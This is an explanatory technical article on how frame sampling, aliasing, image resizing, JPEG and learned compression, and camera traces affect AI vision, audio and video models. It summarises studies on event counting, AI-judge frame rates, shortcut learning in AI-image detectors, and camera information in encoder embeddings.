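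A likely explanation is that video models usually condense each frame separately before later layers compare the results. To detect the drift, the encoder would have to preserve the position of every speckle, which is useless for recognising objects in ordinary videos. If it drops those positions, the later layers cannot recover the motion. This explanation may be incomplete, because V-JEPA 2, which encodes neighbouring frames together, also remained at chance after training to detect whether a video contained a hidden shape at all.

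### Counting events at different speeds

Baskar and colleagues made 2,190 synthetic videos to vary the speed of events on its own. In each 24-second clip, a ball hits the walls, an object blinks or a diagram switches from one state to another 0 to 12 times, at 0.5 to 4 events a second. Gemini 3.6 Flash received about one frame a second and had to count the events. Baskar and colleagues called a combination of count and speed reliable if the model was right on at least 8 of 10 clips.

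Gemini reliably counted up to 12 switches between states when they came at one per second or slower, but only up to 2 at 1.5 per second. We would expect sampling to cause a breakdown at this point. At one switch per second, each state lasts long enough for a frame to catch it. At 1.5 per second, each state lasts only two-thirds of a second, and some fall between frames. Blinks are shorter than the gaps between frames, and Gemini could not reliably count even a single blink at any speed.

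Faster sampling helped up to a point. At four frames a second, Gemini's accuracy on the bouncing ball rose from 19.6 to 29.3 per cent. At ten frames a second, more than twice the fastest event rate, Gemini could reliably count one bounce at every speed but still failed on longer sequences.

Baskar and colleagues also asked Gemini to list the time of each event and scored the lists by F1, which combines the share of reported events that were real with the share of real events that were reported. At four frames a second, the counts improved, but F1 was only 3.7 per cent, compared with 36.6 per cent for the ordinary video. In 28.3 per cent of clips, Gemini gave the right count but a list that did not support it. Receiving a series of stills instead of a video might have confused its timing, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which receives only stills, scored above 60 per cent at both one and two frames a second,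 averaged over the tasks.

In another test, Baskar and colleagues removed the need to search for the bounces by giving Gemini three frames for each one, taken 0.1 seconds before contact, at contact and 0.1 seconds after. Its accuracy rose to 68.6 per cent. It was almost perfect for up to five bounces, but fell to 57 per cent at eight and was near zero at ten or more. The model could have simply counted the groups of frames, which makes its failure on long sequences more striking.

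Sampling frames around the switches, instead of evenly at two a second, lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the diagram that switches states from above 55 per cent to 8.5 per cent. The same method raised its score on blinks from 14.4 to 76.4 per cent. A few frames around an event are enough to show a flash of light, but Baskar and colleagues think that following a sequence of states also requires the frames between switches. They could not test GPT-5.6 Sol at higher rates because the service accepted at most 50 images per request, and a 24-second clip at four frames a second has 96 frames.

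### When the model is the judge

Developers now use AI models to grade the output of other models, so a grader's frame rate can change published scores. In *LabInstruct*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked eight video generators to show how to carry out 204 laboratory tasks, such as pipetting a liquid. An AI judge then marked each step on a video's checklist as done, not done or impossible to judge.

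Changing only the frame rate at which the judge sampled the videos changed the results considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same videos a mean score of 22.6 out of 100 at two frames a second, 30.7 at four and 35.2 at eight. The same three generators led at every rate, but Wan 3.0 rose from third place to first as its score went from 24.9 to 48.9. Gemini 3.7 Flash's scores as the judge varied much less, with means between 34.5 and 36.3.

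The scoring rule helps explain the rise. Fu and colleagues count a step that is impossible to judge as a failure, so a brief action that falls between two frames lowers the generator's score even if the video shows it correctly. But the higher scores were less accurate. Human raters gave the eight generators an average of 21.4, and the judge's scores typically differed from theirs by about 9 points at two frames a second and about 14 at eight. The judge was too harsh on two of the best generators at the lower rate and far too generous to the weak ones at the higher rate.

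### Sound and heart recordings

A sound recording at 8,000 readings a second, the old telephone standard, contains nothing above its Nyquist frequency of 4,000 hertz (cycles a second). Much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies above that, which is why people spell out names on the phone. A speech model that resamples its audio to 16,000 readings a second receives nothing above 8,000 hertz.

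Models can fail even on the sound that remains after slow sampling. Most audio models work at a single sampling rate, so software first converts recordings made at other rates. *Dissecting Performance Degradation in Audio Source Separation Under Sampling Frequency Mismatch* (Imamura, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of this conversion on models that split a song into vocals, bass, drums and everything else. The models were trained on music sampled at 44,100 readings a second. The researchers reduced the test songs to 8,000 readings a second, then converted them back to 44,100. The conversion back up uses the sinc formula above to fill in values between the readings, so the converted songs have the right number of readings but no sound above 4,000 hertz.

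Quality was measured as a signal-to-distortion ratio, which compares the power of the true sound with that of the error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For vocals, Conv-TasNet's score fell from 5.95 to 0.91 decibels, so the true sound went from about 3.9 times as powerful as the error to only 1.2 times. The score of a newer model, SCNet, hardly changed (9.46 to 9.33).

Imamura and colleagues suspected that the empty band caused the problem because it had never appeared in the models' training data. To test this, they added a little random noise to the interpolation formula, which fills the band above 4,000 hertz with meaningless sound that follows the rhythm of the real sound. Conv-TasNet recovered to 5.06 decibels. A small network that learned its own interpolation worked about as well on the one model they tested it with. It folded low frequencies into the high band, which is deliberate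 aliasing. Adding plain noise to the finished recording did not help, probably because it also covered the real sound.

The added sound contains no new information about the singer. It helps because the model could not use the vocals already present below 4,000 hertz without something in the upper band. Performance tended to drop most in models that give more detail to low frequencies, though Imamura and colleagues do not establish why.

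A lower sampling rate can be harmless, as heart recordings show. Hospital electrocardiograms (ECGs) typically take 500 readings a second. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art for ECG Analysis through Structured State Space Models* (Mehari and Strodthoff, 2022) found no evidence that a classifier did better with 500 readings a second than with 100. The slower recording still represents frequencies up to 50 hertz, which cover most of the shape of a heartbeat. But a result for common diagnoses does not extend to every signal. A pacemaker's pulse lasts roughly half a millisecond, while readings at 500 a second are 2 milliseconds apart. Without a filter, a reading would land on the pulse about a quarter of the time, and the filter that prevents aliasing flattens the pulse into a small bump.

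### Aliasing in space

The same theorem applies to sampling in space, with frequency measured in cycles per pixel instead of cycles per second. When a sensor or a resizing program samples fine stripes too sparsely, they appear as broad bands. MRI scanners that skip measurements to save time produce a related effect.

Aliasing also occurs inside neural networks. Many image networks shrink their internal maps by keeping every second value. If a row of alternating dark and light columns has the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, this leaves 0, 0, 0. If the picture shifts by one pixel, it leaves 1, 1, 1. A shift that no person would notice changes the area from completely dark to completely light in the network's smaller map.

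In *Why Do Deep Convolutional Networks Generalize So Poorly to Small Image Transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) found that slightly shifting or rescaling an image could drastically change a network's answer. They traced this partly to network designs that ignore the sampling theorem. Training on shifted images did not fully solve the problem, because the networks became stable only on images similar to their training images.

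The classical remedy is to blur before discarding values. If each value in the striped row is replaced by half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, every value becomes 0.5, and shifting the row no longer changes the result. The blur removes the stripes, but it also keeps the network from receiving a false dark or light area in their place. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) built this blur into several standard networks, which became more stable and more accurate on ImageNet. Azulay and Weiss had found that such filtering was only a partial solution.

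### How resizing changes a score

Shrinking the street photo from the first section for a model reduces lettering 20 pixels tall to 11 pixels, or to about 6 on the older Claude models. A developer can avoid this by sending a crop of the original at full size.

The method of shrinking an image matters as well as the amount. Suppose a program reduces a picture from 1,024 pixels wide to 299, so that each new pixel covers about 3.4 old ones in each direction. A proper method averages all of them. A common shortcut, bilinear interpolation with a fixed width, uses only the nearest two in each direction, so only about a third of the original pixels (58 per cent in each direction) affect the result. A thin line can break into dots or vanish, depending on where it falls.

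Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2022), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, showed that this affects how researchers score image generators. A standard score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), passes real and generated pictures through an encoder that expects 299 by 299 pixels. It then compares the mean m and the covariance C (how the features vary together) of the two sets of encodings:

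FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and a lower FID means that the generated pictures resemble the real ones more closely. Parmar and colleagues found that the default resizing in several widely used software libraries did not widen its filter when shrinking a picture, and that the resulting aliasing changed the encodings. The same generator could therefore get a different FID depending on which library resized its pictures, sometimes by enough to matter when comparing two generators. The researchers released a version of FID with a fixed, properly filtered resizing step so that different laboratories could compare their scores.

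## What does JPEG compression remove, and what does it add?

Cameras usually save a photo as a JPEG before any software resizes it for a model. The format dates from 1992, and *The Role of Lossy Compression in Digital Image Forensics* (Hofer, 2026) describes it as still the most prominent one on the web. Like an 8-bit file, a JPEG saves space by rounding, but it first converts the picture into a form where most of the rounding falls on details that people hardly see. JPEG's designers based the amount of rounding on experiments with human viewers.

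### The algorithm, step by step

The encoder (here, the software that writes the file) first replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with a brightness value Y and two colour values, Cb and Cr:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

Cb = 128 + 0.564(B − Y)

Cr = 128 + 0.713(R − Y)

Converting an image from RGB to YCbCr loses almost nothing, but it lets the encoder treat brightness (Y) and colour (Cb and Cr) differently. People see fine detail in brightness much better than in colour, so encoders typically keep Y for every pixel and average Cb and Cr over squares of two by two pixels. Four pixels then need six numbers instead of twelve. This step, called chroma subsampling, harms thin coloured details. A red line one pixel wide, on a grey background of the same brightness, fills half of each square it crosses, so the decoded picture shows a line two pixels wide with half the colour.

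The encoder next cuts Y, Cb and Cr into blocks of 8 by 8 values, subtracts 128 from each value and applies the discrete cosine transform:

F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ Σ f(x,y) cos((2x+1)uπ/16) cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

The sums run over the block's columns x and rows y, and C is 1/√2 at zero and 1 otherwise. Each of the 64 coefficients measures how strongly the block contains a wave pattern with frequency u across and v down. F(0,0) is eight times the block's average. The coefficients hold the same information as the 64 pixels, and the reverse transform gives the pixels back.

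Most of the information JPEG discards is lost during quantization. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step from an 8 by 8 quantization table and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies that number by the same step. The steps are larger for higher frequencies, which people see less well.

Suppose a block has coefficients of 12 and 30, both with a step of 40. The encoder divides each by 40 and rounds the results to 0 and 1. The decoder multiplies these by 40 and gets 0 and 40, so the first detail is lost and the second is a third stronger than it was. For a wave that runs both across and down the block, a coefficient of 12 is a ripple of at most 3 brightness levels out of 255, and a step of 40 erases every such ripple of less than 5 levels.

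The quality setting, from 1 to 100, scales the whole table. In the JPEG standard's example table, a few middle frequencies have a step of 40 at quality 50. Under the usual scaling rule, their step falls to 16 at quality 80, and the two coefficients become 16 and 32. At quality 96 the step is 3, and both coefficients are unchanged.

The last step compresses the numbers without further loss. The encoder reads each block in a zigzag from low to high frequencies, which groups the many zeros into long runs that it can store as counts. It then gives shorter codes to more common values.

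### Block edges, ringing and traces of earlier files

JPEG rounds each block separately, so the difference in brightness between neighbouring blocks can grow. At quality 10 the step for F(0,0) is 80, so a block's average can change only in jumps of 10 brightness levels. If two neighbouring patches of sky have averages of 100 and 104, the decoder restores them as 98 and 108. The difference increases from 4 levels to 10, which creates a straight edge between the blocks that was not in the sky.

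Ringing is the faint ripples that appear beside a sharp edge, such as the edge of a black letter on white paper. The encoder represents the edge as a sum of many waves that cancel each other out away from it. When the encoder rounds some of these waves to zero, the rest no longer cancel, and the ripples become visible.

Saving a picture as a JPEG twice leaves further artifacts. At quality 50, with a step of 40, a coefficient of 22 rounds to 40. If someone first saves the picture at quality 80, with a step of 16, the 22 rounds to 16, which then rounds to 0 at quality 50. Two files with the same quality setting can therefore differ because one was previously saved at another quality, even if the earlier file no longer exists.

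Encoders also differ because the JPEG standard specifies how to decode a file but leaves much of the encoding open. Hofer describes how version 6b of libjpeg, the usual JPEG software from about 1998 to 2009, rounded its colour averages in a way that made every second column of the colour channels slightly brighter. Mozilla's mozjpeg alters some coefficients to make the file smaller.

### Recognising objects in compressed pictures

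Moderate compression should do little harm to a model that names whole objects, because the outlines and shading that distinguish a dog from a bus lie mostly in the low frequencies, which JPEG quantizes in small steps. ImageNet-C, the older benchmark of digitally altered photographs, accordingly tests JPEG only at severe settings, from quality 25 down to 7.

Such a test also starts from pictures that are already compressed. Most ImageNet photographs are JPEGs of quality 96, so the benchmark measures the effect of further compression and cannot show what the original compression removed. The loss at quality 96 is small for ordinary objects, but it matters more when the answer depends on traces only a few brightness levels strong, as in telling photographs from AI-generated pictures.

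### Detectors that learned the file format

GenImage, a large dataset for training detectors of AI-generated pictures, takes its real photographs from ImageNet and its generated pictures from eight image generators. The photographs are stored as JPEGs and the generated pictures as PNGs, which are compressed without losing data. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) suspected that detectors were partly learning this difference, a shortcut that would also work on GenImage's test pictures.

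They trained ResNet-50, the classifier from the camera experiments, on pictures from one generator at a time. Each detector was almost perfect on new pictures from the same generator and much worse on pictures from most others. When they compressed the generated test pictures, accuracy fell steeply even at quality 95, because the detectors classified most of those pictures as real. The detectors still rarely misclassified real photographs.

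This result alone doesn't show that the detectors had learned to recognise JPEGs. Generators leave faint patterns in their pictures, and compression may have erased the patterns the detectors were correctly looking for. Either cause would make a generated picture pass as real.

To separate the two, Grommelt and colleagues tested PNGs of real faces, because real photographs contain no generator patterns for compression to erase. The detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney correctly classified 80.5 per cent of the PNGs as real. When the researchers compressed the same faces as JPEGs, the figure rose to 94.8 per cent at quality 95, 98.9 per cent at quality 90 and 100 per cent at quality 60. Compression itself was pushing the detector towards "real", but the detector had already classified most of the PNGs correctly, so the format was only part of what it had learned.

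Grommelt and colleagues then retrained the detectors on photographs of JPEG quality 96 and generated pictures compressed at the same quality. The table gives the average accuracy on compressed test pictures across all pairs of training and test generators. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Quality of the test pictures | Trained on the original GenImage | Trained on matched JPEGs |
|---|---|---|
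| 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

Matching the formats clearly helped, but the retrained detectors still performed poorly at the lower qualities. Either heavy compression erases much of the evidence, or the detectors never learned to use what survives.

Picture size was a second shortcut. Each generator makes pictures of a fixed size, while photographs vary, and the software shrinks both to 224 by 224 pixels, so a detector can pick up how much each picture was shrunk. When Grommelt and colleagues matched sizes as well as formats, average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7 to 82.7 per cent, even though the training set fell from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000. The same change lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points for detectors trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion and tested on pictures from Wukong, because the two generators share an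 output size, which had inflated the original score.

Grommelt and colleagues list five other datasets with a gap between real and generated pictures similar to the one in GenImage. In one of them, the photographs had been JPEGs before someone saved them as PNGs, which changes the file type but does not undo the earlier rounding.

The choice of real photographs can reverse a detector's results. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) tested existing detectors on pictures from DALL·E 3. One detector had an AUC of 0.995 when the real pictures came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. When they came from another collection, RAISE, its AUC was 0.002, meaning it nearly always rated the real photographs as more suspicious than the generated ones. Cozzolino and colleagues suspect JPEG bias in such cases, but the evidence is indirect because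 the generated pictures also differed between the two tests.

### What audits found in 2026

Some newer detectors need no training on generated pictures, which should keep them from learning a dataset's file formats. One kind passes a picture through the part of an image generator that compresses and rebuilds pictures, then measures how much the picture changed. Generated pictures tend to change less than photographs.

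Zhou and Wang tested this method on 1,500 GenImage pictures in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (June 2026). One version appeared to improve with compression, as its AUC rose from 0.740 on the original files to 0.762 at quality 50. When Zhou and Wang first re-saved every picture at quality 95, so that real and generated files had the same final compression, the AUC rose only half as much, from 0.749 to 0.760. Almost all of that rise came from one generator, BigGAN. For a version that used a different network to compare pictures, the AUC fell as expected, from 0.835 to 0.775.

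Re-saving everything changed the scores on uncompressed pictures by no more than 0.01. For these detectors, the format gap mainly distorted the conclusions about how well they withstand compression. Other choices, such as whether to resize the pictures, affected scores far more. One version scored 0.911 on BigGAN with pictures resized to 512 pixels and 0.528 with pictures at their original size. The audit used only 100 pictures per generator, so small differences mean little, but this one is large.

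Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, found a subtler problem in September. They had tested a system that combines several detectors on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces, all JPEGs of the same size, so file type could not distinguish the classes. After a reviewer asked, they examined the quantization tables, which every JPEG stores in its header, for the first 250 pictures of each class. In this sample, all the real faces shared one table, whose steps add up to 1,483, and all the generated faces shared another, whose steps add up to 375. These sums are close to those of the JPEG standard's example brightness table at qualities 80 and 95, respectively. A program could sort those pictures perfectly without decoding any of them.

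Singh and colleagues did not measure how much their detectors benefited from compression cues. The best detector had an AUC of 0.996 on the faces but 0.456 on 80 screenshots, where the confidence interval includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The screenshots may have lacked a compression cue that the detector used on the faces, or it may simply transfer badly to pictures that are not faces. Re-saving both classes of faces at the same setting and scoring them again would help separate these explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

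One of their detectors already re-saves every input at quality 100 to keep compression history from acting as a cue. This probably achieves little, because every quantization step is 1 at quality 100, so a coefficient that earlier compression rounded to a multiple of 16 stays very close to that multiple.

Fixing the formats may not remove every shortcut either. In *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors turn to other, unknown shortcuts once researchers suppress the familiar ones. Part of their evidence is that the training error drops sharply within about 100 steps. This is weak support on its own, because the error would also drop quickly if the detector learned a real cue that was easy to pick up.

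### Compression that invents detail

JPEG's failures are usually visible as blocks, blur or ripples. A newer kind of compression replaces the cosine transform with neural networks. One network turns the picture into a compact set of numbers, which the software rounds and packs, and another network rebuilds a picture from them. Training minimises

R + λD

where R is the size of the file, D is the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture, and λ sets how much that difference counts. Developers often choose a D that rewards pictures for looking realistic. The rebuilding network can then fill gaps with plausible texture at almost no cost in file size, and some of that texture is wrong.

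Hofer calls the result a miscompression when it changes what a detail means. In her examples, people vanish from a background, a bag changes colour and an 8 looks like a 6. She compares miscompression to a bug that David Kriesel exposed in 2013, in which office scanners replaced a 6 with an 8 because their compression method reused one small image for characters that looked alike. The manufacturer could correct that bug, whereas miscompressions follow from the way learned compression works.

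Hofer and Rainer Böhme measured how often learned compression changes the meaning of a picture. They compressed 1,563 pictures with six learned methods, and three trained labellers marked every change of meaning they found. At 0.25 bits per pixel, about a hundredth of the size of an uncompressed picture, roughly half of the results contained at least one change. At 0.75 bits per pixel, about a fifth did. The reference version of JPEG AI, a learned standard published in 2025, produced such changes in 64.5 per cent of pictures at 0.25 bits per pixel.

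Two versions of the same method, compared at the higher rate, differed only in the measure of D used in training. The version trained to minimise plain pixel error produced miscompressions in 3.2 per cent of pictures, and the one trained on a measure closer to human perception did so in 15.2 per cent. All these percentages are rough because the labellers agreed only modestly, with scores between 0.29 and 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

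In *When the Codec Hallucinates*, Hofer and Böhme (2026) tested whether other people see these changes as the researchers do. They asked 115 people to imagine that someone else had received a slightly different version of a photo they had posted. Each person compared 12 pairs of pictures side by side. Six pairs included a miscompressed image, three an ordinary JPEG, two an image that had gone through learned compression without changing meaning, and one an identical copy of the original. Anyone who noticed a difference rated it on three six-point scales.

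Compared with other versions of the same scenes, miscompressed pictures scored about one point higher for the risk of a misunderstanding, one point higher for looking deliberately edited, and 0.7 points lower for looking accidentally distorted. JPEGs showed the opposite pattern on all three scales. People evidently know what a bad JPEG looks like but have no such experience with learned compression.

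The participants were computer science students with a median age of 21, and the researchers chose the pictures by hand, so the size of the effect could differ for other people or pictures. The effect also varied between scenes. When the red colour of a wind sock disappeared, people rated a misunderstanding as unlikely, perhaps because they noticed only the smoother background. Participants also saw the original beside the altered picture, which a normal recipient would not.

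A model is in the same position as that recipient. If the decoder has drawn a crisp 6, nothing in the picture makes the model less likely to read it as a 6. Hofer and Böhme cite studies in which learned compression hurt performance on computer vision tasks, especially iris recognition. They also cite a study that found that medical images in scientific papers kept as much evidential value under learned compression as under conventional compression at the same file size.

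Learned compression also confuses detectors of AI-generated pictures. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) reports that every detector it tested got worse on JPEG AI pictures and that they began to misclassify genuine photographs as synthetic. Ordinary JPEG did not cause these false alarms but made generated pictures look real. According to the paper, blur does not fully explain the effect. One possible reason is that JPEG AI rebuilds pictures with a neural network, as image generators do, and leaves similar patterns.

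Few people's photos have been compressed with JPEG AI so far. In February 2026, Hofer knew of no consumer device that used it, although developers had demonstrated it on a phone.

### Recovering the picture before the camera changed it

Cameras that invent detail are already in use, and the licence plate with its altered letters came from an AI zoom. Masud and colleagues propose that the camera save a way back to the earlier picture. At the moment of capture, the camera still has the picture A that went into the AI step as well as the result B. It could store both, but the proposed method takes less space. It trains a very small network on that one photo to predict the difference between them, so that

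A ≈ B − Θ(position, Φ(B))

Here Φ is a small encoder that the developers trained in advance for one kind of AI step, such as zoom, and Θ is the part that the camera adjusts for each photo. Together they take up 180 kilobytes, and the camera can save them in a JPEG's metadata.

The per-photo adjustment helps most where the AI step has changed the photo most. Masud and colleagues compared their method with a network that estimated A from B alone. For brightened low-light photos, their scores correspond to a typical error of about 4 brightness levels with the saved network and 18 without it. The errors were about 7 and 11 for enlarged text, and 5.7 and 6.2 for ordinary enlarged photos. This improvement is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the 180 kilobytes carry information about A that B may lack.

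The recovered licence plate is still unreadable because the lens never resolved it, but a viewer can see that the letters were a guess. In the tests, A was not a direct record of the scene either. For the ordinary enlarged photos, it was the output of a more cautious enlarging network, which the researchers treated as authentic.

The method also works only if the metadata stays with the picture, and Singh and colleagues note that ordinary sharing routinely strips it. Claude never receives metadata, so other software would have to run the recovery before the picture reaches Claude.

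## Why can vision models tell which camera took a picture?

Lenses, sensors and image signal processors differ between cameras and leave faint patterns in a photo's pixels, which remain after the metadata is deleted. Sharpening, resizing and JPEG compression leave patterns of their own. Many vision encoders preserve these patterns in their embeddings, so a simple classifier can use the embeddings to predict properties of the camera or the file far more accurately than chance. The most likely reason is that certain subjects tend to appear with certain cameras and settings in the training data, so the patterns help an encoder learn its task.

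### A puzzle solved with colour fringes

An early case comes from *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (Doersch, Gupta and Efros, 2015). The researchers wanted a network to learn about objects without human labels, an approach called self-supervised learning. They cut two square patches from a photo, the second from one of the eight positions around the first, and trained the network to identify that position. A network that can place an ear relative to an eye has probably learned something about faces.

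The researchers left a gap between the patches and shifted each by up to 7 pixels, so that the network could not solve the task by following a line from one patch to the other. For some photos, it could still solve the task without recognising anything, by using chromatic aberration. A lens focuses different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras the green part of the image comes out slightly smaller than the red and blue parts. This leaves green and magenta fringes along edges. The fringes run outwards from the centre of the frame and widen towards its border, so the network can use them to work out where in the frame each patch came from, and solve the task from the two locations.

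When Doersch and colleagues searched for patches similar to a given one, some results came from the same place in other photos, regardless of what those photos showed. This made them suspicious, so they trained a network to predict a patch's coordinates. It did poorly overall, but on the 10% of photos where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the colour fringes raised the error to 0.321, so the fringes accounted for more than half of the network's advantage over guessing the centre on those photos.

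One of their remedies removes the part of each pixel p that lies along a = (−1, 2, −1), the axis from magenta to green:

p′ = p − ((p · a)/(a · a)) a

A fringe pixel with red, green and blue values of (100, 130, 100) becomes (110, 110, 110), which is grey. A leaf of the same green also turns grey, so the remedy removes real information along with the artifact. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) tests a gentler method that blurs the colours but keeps the brightness sharp, much as JPEG files do.

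*Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Minderer, Bachem and colleagues, 2020) lists traces of resizing and compression among other shortcuts found in similar tasks. A network that had to work out which way up a photo was could use the lettering of a watermark.

### Testing 47 encoders

Ten years after the work on colour fringes, Ramos and colleagues examined 47 general-purpose encoders. Of these, 24 had learned by matching pictures with captions, as CLIP does, and 11 from ImageNet's human labels. The other 12 were self-supervised and had learned to produce similar encodings for altered copies of the same picture.

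The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its output. For each possible answer, the classifier multiplies every number in the encoding by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. Its only input is the encoding, so a good score means the encoding already contains the information in an easily usable form.

To test for file settings, the researchers processed ImageNet pictures themselves. For example, they saved each picture with one of six JPEG settings (quality 75, 85 or 95, with or without chroma subsampling) or sharpened it at one of three strengths. The table shows the results for the encoders trained on captions.

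| What the classifier had to identify | Options | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting | 6 | 16.7% | over 80% for the best encoders |
| Strength of sharpening | 3 | 33.3% | over 80% for the best encoders |
| Amount of resizing | 3 | 33.3% | over 80% for the best encoders |
| Camera make | 9 | 11.1% | over 20% for all, over 30% for some |

Self-supervised encoders generally did worst on the file settings. A fourth file setting, the resizing formula, was the hardest for every kind of encoder to identify.

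Testing whether a model's encodings reveal camera make requires photos with known origins, and most datasets don't include that information. Ramos and colleagues therefore collected FlickrExif, a set of 356,459 Flickr photos with their acquisition metadata. They accepted at most ten photos per photographer per month and kept the photographers in the training and test sets separate, so that a classifier could not succeed by learning one person's style. Even the most accurate classifier misidentifies the camera make of most photos, so the encodings contain a statistical trace of the manufacturer but not enough to identify it reliably.

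### Why the researchers masked most of each photo

A photo's subject can also reveal something about the camera. In the dataset's documentation, *FlickrExif*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues note that night photos may have higher ISO values, so a classifier could predict the ISO by recognising that a scene is dark. To rule this out, they covered the central 95 per cent of each photo, which leaves a border about three pixels thick on a picture 224 pixels wide. The encoders could not recognise ImageNet objects from this border, yet the classifiers still predicted camera make and settings well above chance.

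Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that subjects do provide clues. The border left visible by the mask may also reveal more about the camera than most of the photo does, because lens effects such as colour fringes are strongest near the edge of the frame.

Ramos and colleagues had to correct this experiment. They originally masked 90 per cent of each photo and reported that self-supervised encoders retained much less information about the camera than most encoders trained on captions. In the corrected version, they crop every photo in the same way before masking it. The self-supervised encoders now score well above chance too, and the gap between the groups is smaller.

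Cropping could explain the difference. Suppose software shrinks a photo to 256 pixels and an encoder keeps only the central 224, which removes 16 pixels from each side. A 90 per cent mask applied before the crop would leave a border about 7 pixels thick, and the crop would remove all of it. The encoder would then receive a blank picture, so its low score would not measure what it can retain.

### When file settings compete with the subject

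A trace in the encoding matters most if it changes what a model recognises. Ramos and colleagues tested whether it does, using a classifier that compares a picture's encoding with those of labelled training pictures and chooses a label based on the ten most similar.

Suppose the test picture is a dog saved at JPEG quality 75. In one version of the test, all the training pictures of dogs have quality 75 and all the others have quality 95, so the test picture's quality matches only the right answer. In another version, the dogs have quality 95 and everything else has 75, so it matches only the wrong answers. If the encoder represented only the subject of a picture, accuracy would be the same in both versions.

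For many encoders trained on captions, accuracy differed greatly between the two versions. JPEG settings had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Self-supervised encoders were the least affected. For one example picture from Ramos and colleagues, four of the ten most similar pictures showed the right kind of object when all files had the same settings. Eight did when the settings agreed with the subject, and two did when they conflicted.

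This test is deliberately extreme because it builds a separate training set for every test picture. When the researchers assigned the settings at random, or gave all training pictures one setting and the test picture another, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. An ordinary robustness test changes only the test pictures, so it would barely detect the problem.

Cameras can interfere in the same way. The PairCams dataset contains 730 scenes, each photographed twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Encoders had to match a photo from one kind of camera with the photo of the same scene from the other kind. Some were almost perfect when all the wrong options came from the other kind of camera. When the wrong options came from the same kind of camera as the photo being matched, the success rate of these encoders could drop below 85 per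 cent, because they sometimes rated a different scene from a similar camera as a closer match than the same scene.

Both photos in a pair show the same thing, so this is stronger evidence than the Flickr results that the camera itself matters. However, the two kinds of camera were usually made years apart, so two recent phones would probably interfere less.

### How subjects and settings become linked

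Ramos and colleagues could not establish why encoders pick up these traces. In a follow-up, five of the same researchers (Stojnić and colleagues) point to correlations between subjects and settings in the training data.

They measured these correlations with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two sets of categories are unrelated and 1 when one category completely determines the other. It compares the observed number of photos in each combination of categories, O, with the number E that we would expect if the categories were unrelated:

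V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1))), where χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E

Here n is the number of photos and k is the number of categories in whichever set has fewer. Suppose 70 of 100 football photos but only 30 of 100 photos of building land have a long focal length (a zoomed-in view). If subject and focal length were unrelated, we would expect 50 photos in each of the four combinations. Every count is off by 20, so χ² is 4 × 20²/50 = 32 and V is √(32/200) = 0.4.

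In real web pictures, camera settings vary with the subject. About 40 million pictures in Re-LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web images, still have their camera metadata. Stojnić and colleagues used software to sort the captions into 6,238 topics and found that football photos tend to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. Photos of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time, and photos of weddings and eyewear differ in aperture. An encoder that learns to match pictures with captions can therefore use traces of a long lens as evidence for the word "football".

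For JPEG settings in ImageNet, the link is much weaker. V is 0.047 in the usual version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 in a version with about 21,000. Some of this is chance, since a rough calculation suggests that random settings alone would give about 0.03 and 0.04 in datasets of these sizes. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to file settings and camera traces, but that version also has far more pictures and classes, so this comparison alone doesn't show why.

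### Planting a correlation

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers gave each ImageNet class its own JPEG setting and varied the share of pictures that followed the rule. When the settings were completely random, a linear classifier could hardly identify them from the trained network's encodings. As more pictures followed the rule, the classifier became more accurate and the settings had a larger effect on object recognition.

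Although only JPEG settings had been linked to the classes, the network's encodings also revealed more about resizing, camera make and aperture. Similar effects appeared with other network designs, and when the classes were linked to picture size instead of JPEG settings.

When a network with five blocks of layers is trained on ordinary ImageNet, the JPEG setting becomes easier to identify up to the third block and then harder, as later layers mainly represent the object. When such a network is trained with a strong planted correlation, the setting keeps getting easier to identify up to the last block. The early layers pick up fine pixel patterns in both cases, and the later layers keep them if they help with the task.

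Because the researchers assigned the settings at random, these runs show that a correlation can cause the sensitivity, though ImageNet's natural correlations are far weaker than most of the planted ones. Random JPEG settings may also train a network to ignore compression, because every class appears at every quality. The network trained without any correlation may therefore be less sensitive than one trained on pictures that all have the same setting.

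### Three sets of web pictures

To test real camera settings, Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million pictures each from Re-LAION-2B. They measured the association (V) between a picture's topic and its combination of camera make, aperture, exposure and ISO.

- A random sample had a V of 0.255.
- Keeping only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings raised V to 0.396.
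- Cutting every topic within a combination down to the size of the rarest one lowered V to 0.166.

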